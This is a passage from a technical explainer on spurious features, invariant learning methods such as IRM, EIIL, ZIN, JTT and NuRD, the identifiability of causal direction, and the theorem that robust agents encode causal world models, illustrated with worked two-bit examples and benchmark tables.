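At a matching rate of 0.1, a cleverer rule can do slightly better than a coin flip in both worlds. The rule outputs the opposite of the bits when they agree and 1 when they differ. It is right 57.5% of the time in World 1 and 52.5% in World 2. But it would be an absurd rule to choose from the training data, where it is right only 20% of the time.

However, if the spurious feature's matching rate can be anything from 0 to 1, no rule beats 50% in every environment. The following calculation, which is not in the paper by Lin and colleagues, uses three test environments and a weighted mixture of them.

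| | World 1, $X_2$ never matches | World 1, $X_2$ always matches | World 2, $X_1$ never matches | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 27/60 | 13/60 | 20/60 | |
| Both bits match $Y$ | 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.1625 |
| Only $X_1$ matches | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0.3375 |
| Only $X_2$ matches | 0 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.3375 |
| Neither matches | 0.25 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.1625 |

If both bits are 1, the label is 1 when both match it and 0 when neither does, and these cases are equally probable in the mixture. If $X_1=1$ and $X_2=0$, the label is 1 when only $X_1$ matches it and 0 when only $X_2$ does, and these cases are also equally probable. The remaining two inputs work the same way. The label is therefore independent of the pair of bits in the mixture, so every rule is right exactly half the time.

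A rule's accuracy on the mixture is the weighted average of its accuracies in the three environments, so at least one of those is 50% or lower. The training distribution is the same in all three cases, so a learner's expected accuracy is at most 50% in at least one of them, even though copying the stable feature would have given 75% or 85%.

### Every pooled distribution has a rival explanation

The same ambiguity arises with other numbers. Lin and colleagues treat the direct causes of the label as the stable features, $X_v$, and call the others spurious, $X_s$. They prove in Theorem 1 that, under a mild condition, any pooled distribution $P(X,Y)$ from such a process could also have come from a process with a different set of stable features, $X_v'$, which includes at least some of the features that were spurious in the first.

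The proof swaps the roles of the features. With one feature of each kind, draw $X_s$ from its observed distribution, then the label given $X_s$, then $X_v$ given both. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(X_s)\,P(Y\mid X_s)\,P(X_v\mid Y,X_s)=P(X_v,X_s,Y).$$

We can write each step as an equation in a structural causal model, because a suitable function of $X_s$ and uniform random noise can reproduce any conditional distribution of $Y$, and the same is true for $X_v$. Applying the recipe to World 1 gives the pooled distribution of World 2. If there are several stable features, we need to swap only one and can leave the rest among the causes.

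The theorem concerns which features are stable and does not bound a predictor's error. The rival process can also be implausible. For the cow photographs, grass would have to cause the label "cow", and grass and the label would together have to produce the animal's shape. Ruling this out requires knowledge about cows from outside the training data.

### Coloured digits

The two-bit example is modelled on Coloured MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits in red or green. Shape corresponds to $X_1$ and colour to $X_2$, so the benchmark follows World 1. Lin and colleagues built a counterpart that follows World 2, where colour is stable and shape is spurious. In both test sets, the spurious feature matches the label 10% of the time.

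They compared ERM and IRM with EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) and LfF (learning from failure), two methods that try to avoid spurious features without environment labels.

| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

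A predictor that only copied colour would score 10% and 85% on the two datasets, and one that only copied shape would score 75% and 10%. ERM and LfF evidently rely mostly on colour in both datasets, while EIIL relies mostly on shape. Only IRM switches from one feature to the other, and it is the only method given information that differs between the two cases.

The two-bit example also shows why EIIL picks shape. *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) starts with a reference model, usually from ordinary training. It then splits the training data into two artificial environments so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them, and runs a method such as IRM on the two environments. Here the reference model copies $X_2$, so the most extreme split puts the examples with $X_2=Y$ in one environment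 and those with $X_2\neq Y$ in the other. In both, $X_1$ matches the label 75% of the time ($0.6375/0.85$ and $0.1125/0.15$), so it looks perfectly stable. EIIL follows the same steps in World 2, where picking shape is wrong.

Creager and colleagues prove that this division is the most extreme one when the reference model uses only the spurious feature. They also state that the method needs either prior knowledge of the spurious feature or a reference model that extracts it. EIIL thus assumes that ordinary training relies on the wrong feature, as it sometimes does. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land, EIIL improved accuracy on the group of images with the lowest accuracy by 18% relative to ordinary training.

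### A robust rule that no learner can reliably find

In the two-bit example the features differ in strength, so a learner could at least adopt a policy such as distrusting the stronger one. The theorem of Puli and colleagues removes this difference. It also gives the learner more knowledge about the kind of shift to expect. As in their definition of stability, only the relation between the spurious feature $z$ and the label varies, so with $x^*$ for the stable feature, every environment $D$ in a family has the form

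$$p_D(y,z,x^*,x)=p(y,x^*)\,p_D(z\mid y)\,p(x\mid z,x^*).$$

By the theorem, for every learning algorithm there is such a family of environments where some predictor is 90% accurate in all of them, but the algorithm, after training on one, is at most 50% accurate in another.

For the proof, let the label be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The stable feature $x^*$ matches the label with probability 0.9, and the spurious feature $z$ matches it with probability $\rho$, which varies between environments. In Family 1 the input is $(x^*,z)$, and in Family 2 it is $(z,x^*)$. At $\rho=0.9$ both coordinates match the label 90% of the time, independently of each other, so swapping them doesn't change the distribution. Both families therefore contain this environment, and the training data come from it.

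The proof then checks which rules do well throughout Family 1. There are four possible inputs, hence 16 rules, and it is enough to look at $\rho=0$ and $\rho=1$. Five of the rules show the pattern:

| Rule | Accuracy at $\rho=0$ | Accuracy at $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the first coordinate | 90% | 90% |
| Copy the second coordinate | 0% | 100% |
| Reverse the second coordinate | 100% | 0% |
| Output $+1$ only for the input $(+1,-1)$ | 95% | 45% |
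| Always output $+1$ | 50% | 50% |

Only the rule in the top row beats 50% in both columns. For each input, following the first coordinate adds 45 percentage points to one of the two accuracies, and contradicting it instead adds 5 points to the other. A rule that contradicts it on any input therefore scores 50% or less in at least one column.

In Family 2 the first coordinate is the spurious feature, and at $\rho=0$ it is always the opposite of the label, so the one rule that survived Family 1 has zero accuracy in that environment. Whatever rule the learner returns from the shared training distribution, one of the families contains an environment where that rule does no better than chance.

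The averaging argument, with weights 41/90, 9/90 and 40/90 on the three corresponding environments, also covers a learner whose choice varies from sample to sample, which a check of fixed rules does not. The result depends on letting the spurious relation reverse, because if $\rho$ could never fall below 0.5, copying either coordinate would always be at least 50% accurate.

### An auxiliary variable

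Lin and colleagues propose choosing between the two sets using an extra variable $Z$ that accompanies each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, also called ZIN, learns a function $\rho(Z)$ (not the matching rate above) that assigns examples to environments. It chooses the assignment that makes the relation between the selected features and the label vary as much as possible across environments. It selects features whose relation to the label varies little even under that assignment, while keeping the prediction error low.

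Let $H(Y\mid\cdot)$ be the uncertainty about the label that remains, on average, once the listed variables are known. ZIN needs two conditions:

1. For every assignment $\rho$, $H(Y\mid X_v,\rho(Z))=H(Y\mid X_v)$. In other words, $Z$ adds nothing about the label once the stable features are known.
2. For every spurious feature $X_s^k$ there are an assignment $\rho$ and a constant $C>0$ with $H(Y\mid X_s^k)-H(Y\mid X_s^k,\rho(Z))\ge C$. Some division of the data therefore exposes each spurious feature.

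Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions are sufficient for choosing among observed features, assuming that the predictors are flexible enough, that every feature adds some information about the label, and that adding other features doesn't hide a spurious one. Under similar assumptions, the conditions are also necessary for ZIN, which discards stable features if Condition 1 fails and keeps spurious ones if Condition 2 fails. Another method might work with different information.

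In World 1, the true environment label would serve as $Z$. Knowing it leaves $H(Y\mid X_1)$ at 0.811 bits but lowers $H(Y\mid X_2)$ from 0.610 to 0.595. Both conditions hold, but the drop is small, so detecting it would take a fairly large sample.

The training data cannot replace $Z$. If the assignment of examples to environments may depend on the label, it can put every example labeled 1 in one environment and every example labeled 0 in the other, which makes even a stable feature look unreliable. EIIL allows the same thing because it lets each training example be assigned freely. Lin and colleagues simulate what happens when a condition fails. Their examples have map coordinates $r_1$ and $r_2$, and the spurious feature's reliability changes only along $r_2$. The stable feature predicts 80% of labels.

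| Variable used as $Z$ | Condition that fails | Worst test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $r_1$ and $r_2$ | None | 77.25% |
| $r_2$ | None | 77.21% |
| $r_1$ | 2 | 16.84% |
| The inputs $X$ | 1 | 25.99% |
| $X$ and $Y$ | 1 | 58.85% |

ERM's worst accuracy in this setting was 16.60%, so using $r_1$ was practically useless. In another simulation, the spurious feature's reliability changed over time and $Z$ was time. ZIN's worst accuracy there was 85.36%, compared with 85.47% for IRM with the true environments, 57.31% for ERM and 16.80% for EIIL.

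On real data the gains were smaller but still considerable. One task was to detect smiles in celebrity photographs, where smiling was correlated with gender. ERM's worst accuracy was 47.58%. ZIN reached 47.62% with one other annotation as $Z$, 63.47% with four and 67.27% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.03%. One of the seven annotations was high cheekbones, which smiling arguably makes more visible, so Condition 1 may not hold exactly. Another task was to predict house prices, training on houses built up to 1950 and testing on later ones. Using construction year as $Z$ cut the worst squared error from 0.67 to 0.48.

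The results were closer on a land-cover task with training data from outside Africa and test data from inside it. ZIN reached 66.06% test accuracy with location as $Z$ and 62.50% with climate, which helps predict land cover directly and so violates Condition 1. EIIL reached 64.79% without any auxiliary variable. Lin and colleagues suspect that EIIL's reference model had learned the spurious features, as the method requires.

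Checking Condition 1 seems to require already knowing the stable features. In *Provably Invariant Learning without Domain Information*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2023) therefore search the inputs for features that are independent of the label, which they can check directly, and use those as $Z$. If the data are faithful to the causal graph, meaning that no dependence cancels out exactly, such a feature can't be an effect of the label, and Condition 1 follows. The method doesn't need environment labels, but it relies on faithfulness and on the inputs containing features that are independent of the label yet related to the spurious features.

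The two-bit example shows why faithfulness matters. Whether the two bits differ is independent of the label, but splitting the data on this makes both features look unstable, including whichever one is stable. $X_1$ matches the label 94% of the time when the bits agree and 35% when they differ, while $X_2$ matches it 94% and 65% of the time.

Even when the available information determines the stable features, finding them may take too long. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) construct problems with labelled environments (two are enough) in which a single stable direction is hidden among many inputs. Exhaustive search finds this direction from a number of samples that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Any polynomial-time algorithm that did the same would also solve a sparse-recovery problem that they assume to be hard.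 They do not derive this assumption from established hardness results, so the computational barrier is conditional on it.

### Labels for the spurious feature, and substitutes for them

Another way to determine which set of features is stable is to record the spurious feature, $z$, for each training example. *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses these recorded values in a method called NuRD. The method weights each example by $P(y)/P(y\mid z)$, which makes $z$ and the label $y$ independent in the weighted data.

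In the two-bit example, suppose someone reports that $X_2$ is spurious. Examples with $X_2=Y$ get the weight $0.5/0.85\approx0.59$, and the others get $0.5/0.15\approx3.33$. After weighting, $X_2$ matches the label half the time and $X_1$ still matches it 75% of the time, so ordinary training copies $X_1$. If the report names $X_1$ instead, the weights are 0.67 and 2, and training copies $X_2$. The report is the only thing that differs. (Some inputs mix the label with the spurious feature, and for those NuRD adds an independence penalty.)

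Recording the spurious feature for every training example is often expensive, so several methods use a model's mistakes instead. LfF trains two models together. The first model's loss gives more weight to examples that are already easy for it, and the second model's loss gives more weight to examples that are hard for the first. This assumes that spurious features are easier to learn than stable ones. In the coloured-digit test, LfF relied mostly on colour even where colour was spurious.

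*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) proposes a simpler method, JTT. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of steps, collects the training examples that the model gets wrong, and then trains a new model, counting each of those examples $\lambda$ times. The idea is that a model of limited complexity fits the easy spurious pattern first, so its mistakes are mainly examples that break the pattern.

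In the two-bit example, the initial model copies $X_2$ in both worlds. If $\lambda$ is between about 1.9 and 17, the final model copies $X_1$. If $\lambda$ is 1, JTT is the same as ERM and the final model copies $X_2$. The result therefore depends on $\lambda$, which Liu and colleagues choose using a small validation set with labels for the spurious feature. In World 1, these labels can be used to find that copying $X_2$ is always wrong on the examples where $X_2\neq Y$, which leads to choosing a larger $\lambda$. In World 2, using them leads to choosing $\lambda=1$. The validation set supplies information that the training data lack, and Liu and colleagues found these labels essential for tuning.

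With these labels, JTT raised accuracy on the worst group by an average of 16.2 percentage points over ERM across four image and text datasets, but lowered average accuracy by 4.2 points. The gain closed 75% of the gap between ERM and a method that has such labels for all the training data.

### Corrupting the stable content

Puli and colleagues choose between the two sets using knowledge about the stable features instead of the spurious ones. They use a semantic corruption, which is a transformation $T(x)$, possibly random, that removes the stable content. Formally, $T(x)$ is independent of $x^*$ given $z$ in every environment of the family. A model that predicts the label from $T(x)$ can then beat chance only by using the spurious feature, so its predictions can replace $P(y\mid z)$ in the weights above.

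One of their examples has three labels, 1, 2 and 3. The input is three copies of a random number $z$, with the sign of one copy reversed, and the label gives the position of the reversed copy. The distribution of $z$ also depends on the label, in a way that changes between environments. Shuffling the three numbers removes the information about position but preserves their sum, which is always $z$. The shuffled input therefore contains all of the spurious feature, $z$, and no other information about the label.

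They also bound the effect of an imperfect corruption. Let $\epsilon$ be the root-mean-square difference between $P(y\mid T(x))$ and $P(y\mid z)$, averaged over data in which $z$ and the label are independent. If the average of $1/P(y\mid T(x))^2$ is at most $m^2$, then weighting the data with the corrupted inputs instead of the true $z$ changes the resulting distribution by at most $m\epsilon$ in $L_1$ distance. If the corruption also preserves everything $z$ reveals about the label, $\epsilon=0$.

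Puli and colleagues tested NuRD with several corruptions on Waterbirds and on chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the enlarged hearts came from one hospital dataset and 90% of the healthy ones from another. The test data reversed the spurious relation in both tasks.

| Source of the weights | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 68.0% | 65.3% |
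| True labels for the spurious feature | 87.2% | 81.7% |
| Shuffled image patches | 86.9% | 77.0% |
| Centre of the image masked | 86.9% | 78.7% |
| Low frequencies removed | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Bright pixels removed | 86.9% | 71.0% |
| Added random noise | 82.0% | 69.0% |
| Random cropping | 73.7% | 59.9% |

The best corruptions perform almost as well as using the true labels. Random noise, which Puli and colleagues included as a baseline, also does rather well on Waterbirds, so carefully choosing what to remove doesn't account for all of the gain there. The choice seems to matter more on the X-rays.

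Corruption also helped JTT, whose initial model may otherwise learn some stable content too. Shuffling image patches raised its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 86.5% to 89.0%. For another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the corruption shuffled the words, since much of the meaning depends on word order. JTT's worst-group accuracy on that task rose from 71.3% to 74.3%, compared with 67.9% for ERM.

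A corruption fails if it leaves stable features intact or destroys spurious ones. Shuffling patches leaves small stable features intact, such as a bird's beak, and can destroy large spurious ones, such as a dog that often appears beside cows. Without labels for the spurious feature, one cannot measure $\epsilon$, so neither failure can be detected from the training data. In the JTT experiments, Puli and colleagues chose the patch size using validation labels for the spurious feature, so the procedure still relied on some direct information about that feature, even though the corruption itself used none.

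## Causal direction: hidden in observational data, needed for robust adaptation

In the two-bit examples, the learner had to choose between two features. A similar ambiguity arises with a single input. The right response to a shift can depend on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input, and ordinary training data often fit both directions equally well.

### One input and one label

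The following calculation does not come from any paper. Let $X$ and $Y$ be fair bits that agree 80% of the time, and give the learner unlimited labelled examples. It then has to predict $Y$ in a new setting, where it gets unlimited unlabelled inputs. The share of inputs with $X=1$ is now 74%, up from 50%.

If $X$ causes $Y$, only the distribution of $X$ may have changed, with $Y$ still depending on $X$ as before. Copying $X$ is then right 80% of the time, as in training, while always guessing 1 is right only $0.74\times0.8+0.26\times0.2=64.4\%$ of the time.

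If $Y$ causes $X$, the change may have been in $Y$. When the frequency of $Y=1$ rises to 90%, that of $X=1$ rises to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=74\%$. Predicting $Y$ by copying $X$ is again right 80% of the time, but always guessing 1 is now right 90% of the time.

| | $X$ causes $Y$ | $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of $X=1$, training and test | 50%, 74% | 50%, 74% |
| Accuracy of copying $X$ | 80% | 80% |
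| Accuracy of always guessing 1 | 64.4% | 90% |

The left column shows a covariate shift and the right column shows a label shift. The training data and the unlabelled test data are identical in the two cases. The two rules give different answers only when $X=0$, where the probability that $Y=1$ is 20% in the first case and 69% in the second. A learner could hedge by guessing at random there, but its expected accuracy would still fall at least 6 percentage points short of the best rule in one of the cases.

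### Graphs that the data cannot tell apart

Two causal graphs are observationally equivalent if they can produce the same distributions. The graphs $X\rightarrow Y$ and $Y\rightarrow X$ are equivalent unless something restricts the equations, because any joint distribution can be written as either $P(X)P(Y\mid X)$ or $P(Y)P(X\mid Y)$.

With more variables, conditional independence can sometimes distinguish graphs. In $X\rightarrow Z\leftarrow Y$, the two causes are independent, but they generally become dependent once we know their common effect $Z$. In the chains $X\rightarrow Z\rightarrow Y$ and $X\leftarrow Z\leftarrow Y$, and in the fork $X\leftarrow Z\rightarrow Y$, $X$ and $Y$ are generally dependent but become independent once we know $Z$. We can therefore use the data to distinguish the first graph from the other three, but not to distinguish those three from one another. In general,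 if the data include every relevant variable, two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and agree on where two unconnected causes share an effect.

The three-variable model of Arjovsky and colleagues is a chain, $X_1\rightarrow Y\rightarrow X_2$, so it has equivalents. This fork produces exactly the same joint distribution:

$$Y \leftarrow \mathcal{N}(0,2\sigma^2), \qquad X_1 \leftarrow \tfrac12 Y + \mathcal{N}(0,\tfrac12\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + \mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

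$X_1$ was the only safe input in the original model, but in the fork it is an effect of the label. If an intervention sets $X_1$ to one million, the predictor that uses only $X_1$ outputs one million, while $Y$ still varies around zero.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, divided questions about cause and effect into three levels. Level 1 is about association, such as how often $Y=1$ among cases where $X=1$. Level 2 is about intervention, such as how often $Y$ would be 1 if someone set $X$ to 1, which Pearl writes as $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$. Level 3 is about counterfactuals, such as whether $Y$ would have been 0 if $X$ had been 0, in a case where both were in fact 1.

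For the two bits, the level 1 answer is 80% whether $X$ causes $Y$ or $Y$ causes $X$. The level 2 answer is 80% if $X$ causes $Y$, but 50% if $Y$ causes $X$, because changing an effect does not change its cause.

An experiment can answer a level 2 question without answering the corresponding level 3 question. Suppose $X$ causes $Y$, and an experiment finds $Y=1$ in 80% of cases when $X$ is 1 and in 20% when $X$ is 0. At least two mechanisms could produce these results. In the first, $Y$ copies $X$ except when a random error flips it. If both were 1 in a given case, there was no error, so $Y$ would certainly have been 0 if $X$ had been 0. In the second, $Y$ copies $X$ in 60% of cases, is 1 regardless of $X$ in 20%, and is 0 regardless of $X$ in 20%. If both were 1, the probability that $Y$ would have been 0 if $X$ had been 0 is then $0.6/0.8=75\%$.

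*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) proves the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that, for almost all structural causal models, the answers at one level of the hierarchy do not determine all the answers at the next.

"Almost all" here means that the exceptions have zero volume in the space of models. In the example, an experiment finds two probabilities, one for each setting of $X$, which together form a point in a square. They determine the counterfactual only if one of them is exactly 0 or 1, which puts the point on an edge of the square. The edges have no area, so a model drawn from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

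We also cannot check whether a model is an exception. Ibeling and Icard (2021) prove in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that, even with experiments, we cannot statistically verify any condition that would let us infer all level 3 answers from level 2 answers. In the two-bit case, this is because no finite experiment can show that a probability is exactly 1.

The theorem is about the whole set of answers at the next level, so some individual answers may still follow from the data. It also covers only the case where nothing is assumed about the model beyond what the data show. Ibeling and Icard, following Bareinboim and colleagues, see it mainly as a reason to study which causal assumptions permit which conclusions. Fokoué (2026) goes further in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, concluding that systems trained only on observational data, including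 virtually all current language models, are "provably restricted to Level 1 inference". This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a learner may have built-in assumptions, and much of the text that language models train on reports experimental results.

Good predictions after a shift also require much less than all the level 2 answers. Suppose a shift can directly change only the cause, whether that is $X$ or $Y$. As long as the frequency of $Y=1$ stays between 20% and 80%, copying $X$ is the best rule in both cases, so a learner can ignore causal direction. The hierarchy theorem therefore does not by itself show that a learner without causal knowledge will fail.

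### Assumptions that reveal direction

Causal conclusions need assumptions beyond those of purely associational analysis, as Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) note in their review *Causal Inference*. One common assumption is faithfulness, which rules out dependences that cancel exactly. It lets us treat an independence in the data as evidence about the graph, but it can't distinguish the chains from the fork, or $X\rightarrow Y$ from $Y\rightarrow X$.

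Restricting the form of the equations can help identify causal direction from observational data. In *Nonlinear causal discovery with additive noise models* (2008), Hoyer and colleagues assume that the effect equals some function of the cause plus noise that is independent of the cause. An equation of this form usually fits the data in only one direction.

For example, let $X$ be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and let $Y=X+N$, where $N$ is independent of $X$ and is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The noise in $Y$ then has the same distribution for every value of $X$. In the other direction, $X$ must be 1 when $Y=1$, but can be 1 or 2 when $Y=2$. The noise in $X$ would therefore depend on $Y$, so no equation of the form $X=g(Y)+N'$, with $N'$ independent of $Y$, fits. In practice, one fits a regression in each direction and chooses the direction in which the residuals are independent of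 the input.

The method cannot identify the causal direction when the function is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, as in the three-variable model above, because an additive equation then fits in both directions. An additive equation also fits the two fair bits in both directions, because whether they differ is independent of $X$ and of $Y$. The method relies on the structural assumption that noise is additive. Even if an additive equation fits only from $X$ to $Y$, a process with non-additive noise could have produced the same data from $Y$ to $X$.

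Another approach infers causal direction from the speed of learning after a shift. Bengio and colleagues (2020) reasoned that a model with the right causal direction should adapt fastest because it has fewer parts to relearn. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$ in the two-bit example and the frequency of $X=1$ rises to 0.74. A model that stores $P(X)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ has to update one number. A model that stores $P(Y)$ and $P(X\mid Y)$ has to update three: the frequency of $Y=1$ rises from 0.5 to 0.644, the frequency of $X=1$ given $Y=1$ rises from 0.8 to about 0.92, and the frequency of $X=1$ given $Y=0$ rises from 0.2 to about 0.42. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) confirms that the causal model adapts faster by a large factor when the intervention is on the cause. However, the test needs labelled data from after the shift, which the learner in the two-bit example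 doesn't have.

### What a robust agent's decisions reveal

In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask whether an agent that adapts well to a large set of shifts must have learned the causal structure of its environment.

In their setting, an agent observes some variables, makes one decision $D$, and receives a utility $U$ that depends on the decision and the environment. In the two-bit task, the agent sees $X$ and guesses $Y$, and its utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. The agent's regret is the best achievable expected utility minus its own expected utility. Each environment variable has finitely many values, and the causal graph includes all common causes, though the agent need not observe them.

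The shifts are mixtures of local interventions. A local intervention replaces a variable's value $v$ with $f(v)$, where $f$ doesn't depend on any other variable. It can fix a variable at one value, add a constant to it, or flip a bit. A mixture applies one of several such interventions, each with a given probability. Richens and Everitt chose this class because you can describe these interventions without knowing the causal graph. A more general intervention, such as making $Y$ respond to $X$ in a new way, makes no sense if $Y$ causes $X$.

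The agent knows which shift has happened but gets no further training. Adapting to an unknown shift is harder, so it requires at least the same knowledge.

The result depends on two more assumptions. The decision must not affect any environment variable that influences the utility, and no single policy may be optimal for every distribution of the environment. Without the second assumption, an agent could adapt perfectly while knowing nothing about the environment.

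Theorem 1 shows that, for almost all such tasks, the optimal policies under all mixtures of local interventions determine the causal graph over every variable that influences the utility, along with the joint distribution of those variables. This includes variables that influence the utility only through what the agent observes. The exceptions again form a set of zero volume. They include tasks in which a variable changes the spread of the utility but never its average, so no change to that variable alters the best decision.

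Theorem 2 extends the result to agents whose regret is at most $\delta$ under every shift. Their policies determine an approximate causal model, whose error in each conditional probability grows linearly with $\delta$ when $\delta$ is small. Conversely, Theorem 3 shows that the true causal model is enough to find the optimal policy under any such shift, and that a model whose probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon$ gives regret that grows linearly with $\epsilon$.

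Optimal policies give the answers to only some of the questions at level 2 of the hierarchy, but by Theorem 1 these determine all the level 2 answers about the variables that influence the utility. Richens and Everitt point out that one might expect the answers from optimal policies to encode few causal relations, because they depend only on how a single variable, the utility, responds to interventions.

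### Critical mixtures

The proof of Theorem 1 works by finding the exact mixture at which an agent changes its decision. The same method reveals causal direction in the two-bit task.

Consider a mixture that, with probability $q$, sets $Y$ to 1 and lets $X$ arise as usual. With probability $1-q$, it sets $X$ to 1 and $Y$ to 0. Suppose the agent sees $X=1$, and let $p=P(X=1\mid do(Y=1))$. The probability of seeing $X=1$ together with $Y=1$ is $qp$, and the probability of seeing it together with $Y=0$ is $1-q$. An optimal agent therefore guesses 1 when $qp>1-q$ and 0 when $qp<1-q$, which means it switches at

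$$q^*=\frac{1}{1+p}.$$

If $Y$ causes $X$, then $p=0.8$ and the agent switches at $q^*=5/9$. If $X$ causes $Y$, setting $Y$ has no effect on $X$, so $p=0.5$ and the agent switches at $q^*=2/3$. Someone who can apply these interventions and watch the agent's guesses can infer the direction without observing $Y$. To estimate $q^*$, they can draw $q$ at random between 0 and 1 many times and count how often the agent guesses 0.

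For larger graphs, the proof starts with the variables that enter the utility function directly and works backwards through their causes. To study one variable, it fixes all variables that are not on a path from that variable to the utility. Changing these fixed values one at a time shows which of the fixed variables are its direct causes. If the variable has more than two values, a local intervention merges all but one of them, leaving one unknown probability, which the critical mixture determines. The variables between this one and the utility do not complicate this step because earlier steps have already determined how they behave.

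An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. In the two-bit task, the bound of Richens and Everitt allows it to switch anywhere between $q^*(1-\delta)$ and $q^*(1+\delta)$. Converting these limits into estimates of $p$ gives the following ranges:

| Maximum regret $\delta$ | Estimate of $p$ if $Y$ causes $X$ | Estimate of $p$ if $X$ causes $Y$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.02 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
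| 0.10 | 0.64 to 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.67 |

For small $\delta$, the error is at most about $1.8\delta$ in the middle column and $1.5\delta$ in the right one. At $\delta=0.10$ the two ranges overlap slightly, so this critical mixture might not determine the direction. The general procedure adds an arrow only if changing the possible cause moves the estimate by more than the error bounds allow. The resulting graph contains no false arrows but may omit some arrows for weak effects.

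Richens and Everitt tested a simple version of the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden bits, one of which caused the other. In their example, a doctor who can treat either of two diseases but cannot observe them directly must decide whether to prescribe pain relief. By treating one disease across a population and watching how prescriptions change, an observer can learn whether that disease causes the other.

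They expressed the maximum regret as a fraction of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions. With a maximum regret of 30%, the procedure still found the right causal direction in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. The error rate seemed to grow more slowly than linearly with regret. They did not train any agents. They calculated the optimal policy from the true model and picked a decision at random whenever the regret bound allowed the worse one. The simulation therefore shows that one can extract causal structure from imperfect agents, but not that trained systems are robust enough for this to work.

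### What the training data must contain

Suppose a learning method guarantees optimal decisions under every mixture of local interventions. By Theorem 1, its policies determine the causal model. Those policies depend only on the method's training data, its built-in assumptions, and any data it gets from the new settings, so the data and assumptions together must also determine the causal model. Otherwise, two worlds with different causal models could fit the same data and assumptions, and the method's policies could not be optimal in both.

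In the two-bit task, a method with only labelled training examples would have to infer causal direction from $P(X,Y)$, which is impossible without an assumption such as additive noise. Richens and Everitt add that unlabelled inputs from shifted settings can help, because if an intervention on $Y$ changes the distribution of $X$, $Y$ must cause $X$.

This is consistent with the opening example, where unlabelled test inputs didn't help. The agents that Richens and Everitt consider know what the intervention was, whereas the learner in the example saw only that $X=1$ had become more common and didn't know which variable had changed. If it had known that someone had changed the frequency of $Y$, it could have inferred from the rise in $X=1$ that $Y$ causes $X$.

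Slides on the paper from Causal Incentives (2024) summarise the consequence as "impossible to learn causal model => impossible to generalize!" This is too strong, because a method that assumes the right causal direction will generalise correctly, even though nobody could have guaranteed that from the data. For some sets of shifts, generalising doesn't require knowing the direction at all.

Richens and Everitt prove that a robust agent's policy contains the same information as a causal model, so an observer who could query the policy under enough shifts could reconstruct the model. An enormous table listing the best decision for every shift would meet this condition. The theorem does not require the agent to store a graph or reason with one, and the information could have come from the agent's designer instead of from training. So the claim that a robust agent "must have learned" a causal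 model also needs some care.

Some experiments suggest that an explicit causal graph is useful only under certain conditions. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph. With matched training data and full observation of the environment, both kinds of model had the same error outside the training distribution. The correct graph helped when part of the environment was hidden, because it limited how far errors spread. It made no difference when only the agents' policies shifted, and helped most when the joint state of the environment shifted.

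### How much the theorem demands

An agent must have low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every environment variable, including unobserved ones. This is far more than any ordinary robustness test requires. In the two-bit task, an agent that always copies $X$ has zero regret as long as the only possible changes are the moderate ones described earlier. Its policy is then the same whichever variable is the cause, so we can't infer the causal direction from it. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to a smaller set of shifts would still imply some causal knowledge, but they don't prove how much.

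The set does not need to include every kind of shift an agent might meet, because the theorem uses only the agent's behaviour under local interventions. Some shifts it might meet, such as the appearance of a new variable or a bias in which cases enter the data, don't fit naturally into the framework.

To extract the model, an observer also has to know the agent's utility function. A switch at $q=5/9$ indicates that $Y$ causes $X$ if both kinds of correct guess are worth the same. But if a correct guess of 1 were worth 1.6 times as much as a correct guess of 0, an agent would switch at the same point when $X$ causes $Y$.

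The requirement that decisions not affect the environment fits classification and forecasting, where a prediction usually doesn't change the outcome, but it excludes most control problems. *Eliciting Causal Knowledge from Agents* (Ceriscioli, 2026) explains that the only directed path in the graph from the decision to the utility must be a single arrow. A smart sprinkler breaks this rule because its decision affects the utility both directly, since water costs money, and through the wetness of the lawn.

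### Decisions that change the environment

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that an agent must have learned the causal model to adapt to distribution shifts, even when its decisions affect the environment. Their earlier workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives a worked example and a procedure for extracting the model.

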